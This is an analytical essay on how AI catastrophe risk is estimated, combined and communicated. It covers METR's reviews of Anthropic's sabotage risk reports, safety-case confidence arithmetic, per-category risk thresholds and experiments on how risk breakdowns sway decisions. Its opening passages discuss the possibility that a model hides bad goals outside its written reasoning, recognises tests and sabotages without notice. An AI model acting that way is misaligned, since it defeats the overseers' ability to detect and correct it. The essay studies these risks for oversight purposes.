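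METR's main doubt was whether a model could have bad goals that never showed up in its written reasoning. It also thought Opus 4 might sometimes recognize that it was being tested, which would make good behavior less informative. Another significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage on some pathways.

METR could still accept the verdict because sabotage requires several things to go wrong. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 5% chance that a model with such goals is capable enough to carry out sabotage, and a 10% chance that it would then escape notice. Multiplying these gives 0.025%. A reviewer who doubles the first and last figures gets 0.1%, which is four times as high but might still count as very low. One reason METR gave for not worrying much about its other doubts was Opus 4's limited abilities.

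The review's grading system also allows for this. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. The final version lists nine minor issues, three significant ones, and no critical ones. An earlier version had 17 minor and six significant issues, some of which Anthropic fixed. For example, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report, though the verdict stayed the same.

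METR didn't use the verdict's terms very strictly. Its summary agrees that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 is "low", while a later passage calls the risk from internal use "very low". Ten months later, the difference between those two terms was the main news in Anthropic's August report.

METR again agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it called several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when deciding whether to release the model. A few weeks without an incident also can't rule out rare events. If serious incidents happened once every two years on average, about 94% of six-week periods would pass without one.

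METR's May 2026 review of the automated-research section of the February Risk Report separates the argument from the verdict most sharply. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

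METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's agreement therefore supports the verdict but doesn't show that Anthropic's process for reaching verdicts is reliable. That process matters more for the next model, because the outside evidence about that model may not exist yet.

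The August report may not get the same scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review, but thezvi notes that it had not.

### One category at a time

Other developers set limits for each category of risk, which avoids having to combine pathways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse, for AI research and for misalignment. Neither framework requires an overall probability of catastrophe.

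OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, gave each model an overall rating equal to that of its worst category. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because of its ability to persuade people, although the other three categories were "low". Under this rule, the overall rating is never lower than the rating of any category. But it is the same whether one category is "medium" or all four are, so the rule ignores the way separate risks add up.

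A capability threshold also doesn't measure the probability of harm, because two models could both reach "High" in cybersecurity while one had much better safeguards. Category limits are easier to check than an overall verdict because evaluators can test for a specific ability, but knowing that a model is within every limit doesn't tell them how much risk remains.

Redwood Research credits Meta's report on its Muse Spark model with combining the evidence on one category, loss of control, into an overall risk assessment. Redwood also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains substantially more evidence about loss of control, including evidence about monitoring, than xAI's model card for Grok 4.1.

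### Putting numbers on a safety case

A developer could replace words with probabilities by estimating how likely each part of its argument is to be sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and testing how much confidence they deserve.

The example is a safety case for the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two others, that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these rests on further claims and evidence. An analyst gives a probability to each claim at the bottom, called a leaf, and then works upward.

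Barrett and colleagues used two ways of combining the probabilities. The product method multiplies them, as in any AND combination of independent parts. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. The second gives a lower limit that holds even if the parts are dependent:

- product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

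They applied both methods to a small fragment of the safety case with seven components. If each component had a probability of 95%, multiplying the probabilities would give only 70%, and adding up the doubts would give a lower bound of 65%. An overall probability of 95% requires about 99.3% for each component under either method. A safety case with 50 such components would need 99.9% for each.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such high figures, especially for leaves that involve predictions. Someone whose 99.3% confidence is accurate is wrong about once in 140 judgments, so checking that accuracy would take hundreds of similar questions with known answers. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work is enough for a given level of danger, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI.

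Barrett and colleagues propose making the leaf estimates more reproducible through a Delphi study in which language models play all the experts. Other people could rerun the study and read the reasoning, but that wouldn't make the estimates accurate. In benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the ranges from simulated experts contained the right answer at most 80% of the time, which gives little reason to trust a leaf estimate of 99.3%.

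The target can be easier to reach when independent arguments support the same claim. If there are two such arguments, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. As with backup safeguards, a weakness that both arguments share would lower that figure. Barrett and colleagues recommend investigating arguments structured this way, since their own result applies only to independent claims that must all be true.

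Confidence in an argument is also different from the probability of safety. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the reliability of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 95% of the time. The prediction is about the weather, while the 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed calculations also applies here, because the chance that an argument is wrong can add more risk than the argument's own estimate. How much it adds depends on how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong. METR, for example, rejected the argument about automated research but still thought the risk was very low.

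Barrett and colleagues found the process more useful than the final number. It makes developers list possible flaws in their argument (called defeaters in Assurance 2.0) and decide which to investigate first. They suggest ranking defeaters by how likely each is to be a real problem, how much it would damage the argument and how much work resolving it would take. They also want outside critics whose explicit job is to find flaws. This would help with one of METR's complaints about the pilot, that Anthropic hadn't made clear which evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion.

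## How the format changes what decision-makers conclude

A regulator might compare a risk estimate with a limit, a funder might use it to choose between projects, and a member of the public might use it to decide how much to worry. Any of them can decide differently about the same risk depending on whether they see one figure or several.

### One limit or several

Suppose a regulator accepts a risk of at most 1%, and an AI system poses five independent kinds of catastrophe at 0.5% each. The system passes if the regulator applies the limit to each kind separately, but fails if the limit applies to the total, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. To keep the total within 1%, the regulator would have to lower the limit for each kind to about 0.2%.

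A developer could also pass a per-category limit by splitting a category into narrower ones. A 2% risk that exceeds the limit as one category would pass as four categories of about 0.5% each, although the system is no safer.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stricter limits for narrower categories of risk. It gives the example of US rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them. The new rule allows about the same total risk but is more flexible. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would fail the old rule and pass the new one, even though its total risk of 70 in a million is lower than the 90 in a million that the old rule allowed.

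The choice of baseline also affects what decision-makers conclude. Many AI developers assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use this idea inconsistently. If the baseline is the developer's previous model, ten releases in a row could each add half a percentage point of risk and stay under a 1% limit, but together add five points.

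The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its chairs describe it in *AI Act Documents* as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to set its criteria in advance and should release a model only when all "systemic", or large-scale, risks are at acceptable levels. The code therefore sets no numerical limit of its own on each kind of risk or on the total. A company that chose a 1% limit for each risk could meet the condition CSET describes with a total risk of 2.5%, unless its criteria also covered the total.

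Published proposals mostly set limits by category as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, asks developers to set a maximum acceptable risk in each domain, ideally with a probability and a severity. The limit can be the same for every domain, so a developer that tracks more domains could accept more risk in total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* sets a limit for each "type of risk", which can be as broad as all deaths or as narrow as deaths from biological attacks.

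That proposal also warns that limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, it suggests having a different person estimate each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody could easily steer the combined estimate toward a desired answer. The combined estimate could still be too low, as it can with any chain of steps. Because current estimates are so unreliable, the proposal recommends that limits inform decisions without settling them. For now, limits would mainly help developers choose the capability levels at which they add safeguards.

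### Is 10% over five years intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues argue that "many risk-governance frameworks" would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and in their conclusion they change "many" to "most". They cite two documents, both about dams in the United States, which is weak support for a claim about most frameworks.

One of the two is the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The bureau, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm, says its guidelines apply only to its own dams and make no broader claim about what society should accept. It also says an estimate above the guidelines doesn't by itself justify action, because both the estimates and the guidelines are inexact. The bureau assesses each dam's total risk across all the ways it could fail, whereas Saeri and colleagues have no such total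 to compare with a limit.

The claim is still plausible for disasters that kill very large numbers of people. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a UK rule on transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of one in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths. The Delphi figure is about 200 times as high, and its threshold for deaths is a thousand times as large. Even if the experts' estimates were 100 times too high, the true probability would still exceed the UK limit. But a category can also reach 10% because of possible losses of $100 billion, and a limit on deaths can't be used to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

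In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), study co-author Neil Thompson says that risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. Limits in those industries usually apply to a single plant or an hour of flight, while the Delphi figures cover AI worldwide. In aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 100 million hours at exactly that limit, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 10%. That risk is tolerable partly because one crash kills hundreds of people rather than a million. The severity of the outcome therefore supports Thompson's conclusion better than the percentage does.

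Saeri and colleagues are more cautious in a footnote, where they call 10% "a descriptive reference level" rather than an objective threshold. Small changes to their scale of harm could move a category above or below 10%.

### Choosing where to spend

A funder who sees only the total probability of catastrophe can't tell which danger to work on. A list of separate risks helps, but it can still mislead people about how much each project would achieve.

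If two independent risks of extinction have probabilities of 50% and 10%, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Cutting the larger risk by ten percentage points raises this to 54% (0.6 × 0.9), while eliminating the smaller one raises it only to 50% (0.5 × 1). The second gain is smaller because eliminating the 10% risk helps only in the half of futures where the larger risk doesn't kill everyone.

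The priority reverses if the same two figures, 50% and 10%, are the probabilities of steps that must both happen (an AND combination). The chance of catastrophe is then 5%. Reducing the more likely step by ten percentage points lowers that chance to 4%, while reducing the less likely step by the same amount lowers it to zero. A funder therefore needs to know how the probabilities combine as well as how large they are.

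Severity matters too. If the two disasters were damaging but survivable, preventing one would still be worthwhile after the other had happened. Cutting either risk by ten percentage points would then lower the expected number of disasters from 0.6 to 0.5.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how people handle the extinction version of this problem. They analyzed responses from 2,072 Americans recruited online. Participants played the head of an organization with $100 million to spend on three independent risks, and had to minimize the chance that any of the disasters happened. For each risk, they saw its probability and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Each person was given six problems from a set of 120.

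Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of the current chance of survival to the amount by which the full budget would raise that chance. This can favor a project that looks much weaker. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both would be 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%).

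Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure that runs from 0 (everything on one risk) to 1.10 (equal shares), their choices in the first experiment averaged 1.03, while the best choices averaged 0.83. They rightly gave more money to risks that money could reduce a lot, but too little to the risks people were least likely to survive. In a simple model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices, participants gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight they should have.

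Nothing the researchers tried improved the choices. One version described each project by how much it would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster. Another also stated the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is almost the ratio people needed. This addition seemed to confuse participants, since 59% failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues report that average spending didn't differ between versions, but one of their tests could not have found a difference, because the three shares always add up to 100%. Better evidence that the versions led to similar choices is the close correlation between them (0.83 to 0.90).

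If funders also tend to divide money equally among risks, the way an analyst splits up those risks could change where the money goes. Splitting the 10% risk into five smaller ones would turn a list of two risks into a list of six. A funder who gave each risk the same amount would then spend a sixth of the budget on the 50% risk instead of half. The study didn't test this, and its participants were members of the public, not professional funders.

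Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete spending plans, each labeled with its effect on the overall risk. In the example with 50% and 10%, if the whole budget could take ten points off either risk, there might be three plans:

| Plan | Chance of surviving both risks |
|---|---|
| Everything on the larger risk | 54% |
| Half on each | 52% |
| Everything on the smaller risk | 50% |

Decision-makers could choose the first plan without multiplying anything. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and someone would still have to estimate each plan's overall effect, including any dependence between the risks.

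### How readers react to a breakdown

Dividing a risk can also change how worried people are about it. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with about 1,900 participants recruited through a Chinese online platform. In most of them, everyone read a forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Some participants then saw a list of affected industries, while others saw the same list with the 58% divided among the industries, including 8% for logistics and 7% for manufacturing.

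People who saw a forecast broken down into percentages thought large-scale unemployment from AI was less likely and felt less threatened by AI, even when their forecast was slightly worse. In the fourth experiment, people who read that AI would replace 59% of jobs, with percentages for two groups of industries, rated the likelihood of large-scale unemployment at 57 out of 100. People who read 58%, without the breakdown, rated it at 62. In another experiment, those who saw the breakdown were also more supportive of AI research.

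Wu and colleagues think that people average the percentages instead of adding them, so several small numbers make the whole seem small. Some readers may also have found the forecast less believable because of its wording. In English translation, one version says that 28% of the replaced jobs will come from services and 30% from all other industries, but those shares should add up to 100%.

Experts who estimate each part of a risk separately tend to give figures that add up to too much, as support theory predicts. But if the averaging explanation is right, readers who see those figures side by side might worry less than they would about the total.

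*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) looked at whether a higher estimate changes what people do. In its three studies about travel, breaking a description into its parts raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on whether they switched to the train. It had an indirect effect through their intentions, which is weaker evidence that a breakdown changes behavior. The results also held only when people gave emissions as a percentage, not in metric tons. The choice of unit also mattered when the public estimated extinction risk in percentages or odds.

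Neither set of experiments involved a catastrophe or tested people who review catastrophe risks. Reviewers may be less easily swayed because they have time to check the arithmetic. This would be easy to test by giving some reviewers a total and others the same total with a breakdown, then comparing their decisions.

### Doing without a single probability

In CSET's May 2026 brief, Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers are shares of 100%, and whatever is left over is ignorance.

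Lohn calls the evidence for a catastrophe "Belief". "Plausibility" is 100% minus the evidence against it, so it includes everything unknown. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for by the evidence for and against combined. Two experts who both say 25% might then mean very different things:

| | Well-understood risk | Poorly understood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a catastrophe (Belief) | 25% | 0.1% |
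| Evidence against | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 99.6% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

It is useful to know that the first expert thinks the evidence is complete while the second knows almost nothing, and a single figure hides this. A disagreement about probability could also come from a disagreement about the case against catastrophe. In one of Lohn's examples, concerned and skeptical experts whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 have the same Belief.

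Reporting both Belief and Plausibility makes a limit harder to apply, because a decision-maker has more than one number to compare with it. If the limit is 1%, the poorly understood risk is under it when measured by Belief but over it when measured by Plausibility. A rule based on Belief could allow almost anything that nobody has studied, while a rule based on Plausibility could forbid it.

Comparing two options is just as difficult, because the decision-maker has to choose how to treat ignorance, and that choice can change which option looks safer. If one plan has a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 30%, and another has 5% and 10%, the first looks safer by Belief and the second by Plausibility. Lohn's formula gives probabilities of 1.4% and 5.3%, which favors the first plan. But someone could reasonably divide the unknown share equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives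 15.5% and 7.5% and favors the second.

Analysts who combine experts' answers must also choose how to treat the rest of each answer. For two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, the combined Belief is 32% if the rest is treated as ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if it is treated as certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and says their main purpose is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

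The extra answers are probably most helpful for deciding whether to wait. More research is unlikely to change the first expert's 25% much, but it could change the second expert's a lot. A decision-maker who can wait therefore has a reason to fund research on the second risk before choosing. One who can't wait still needs some way to rank the options, and a probability provides one.
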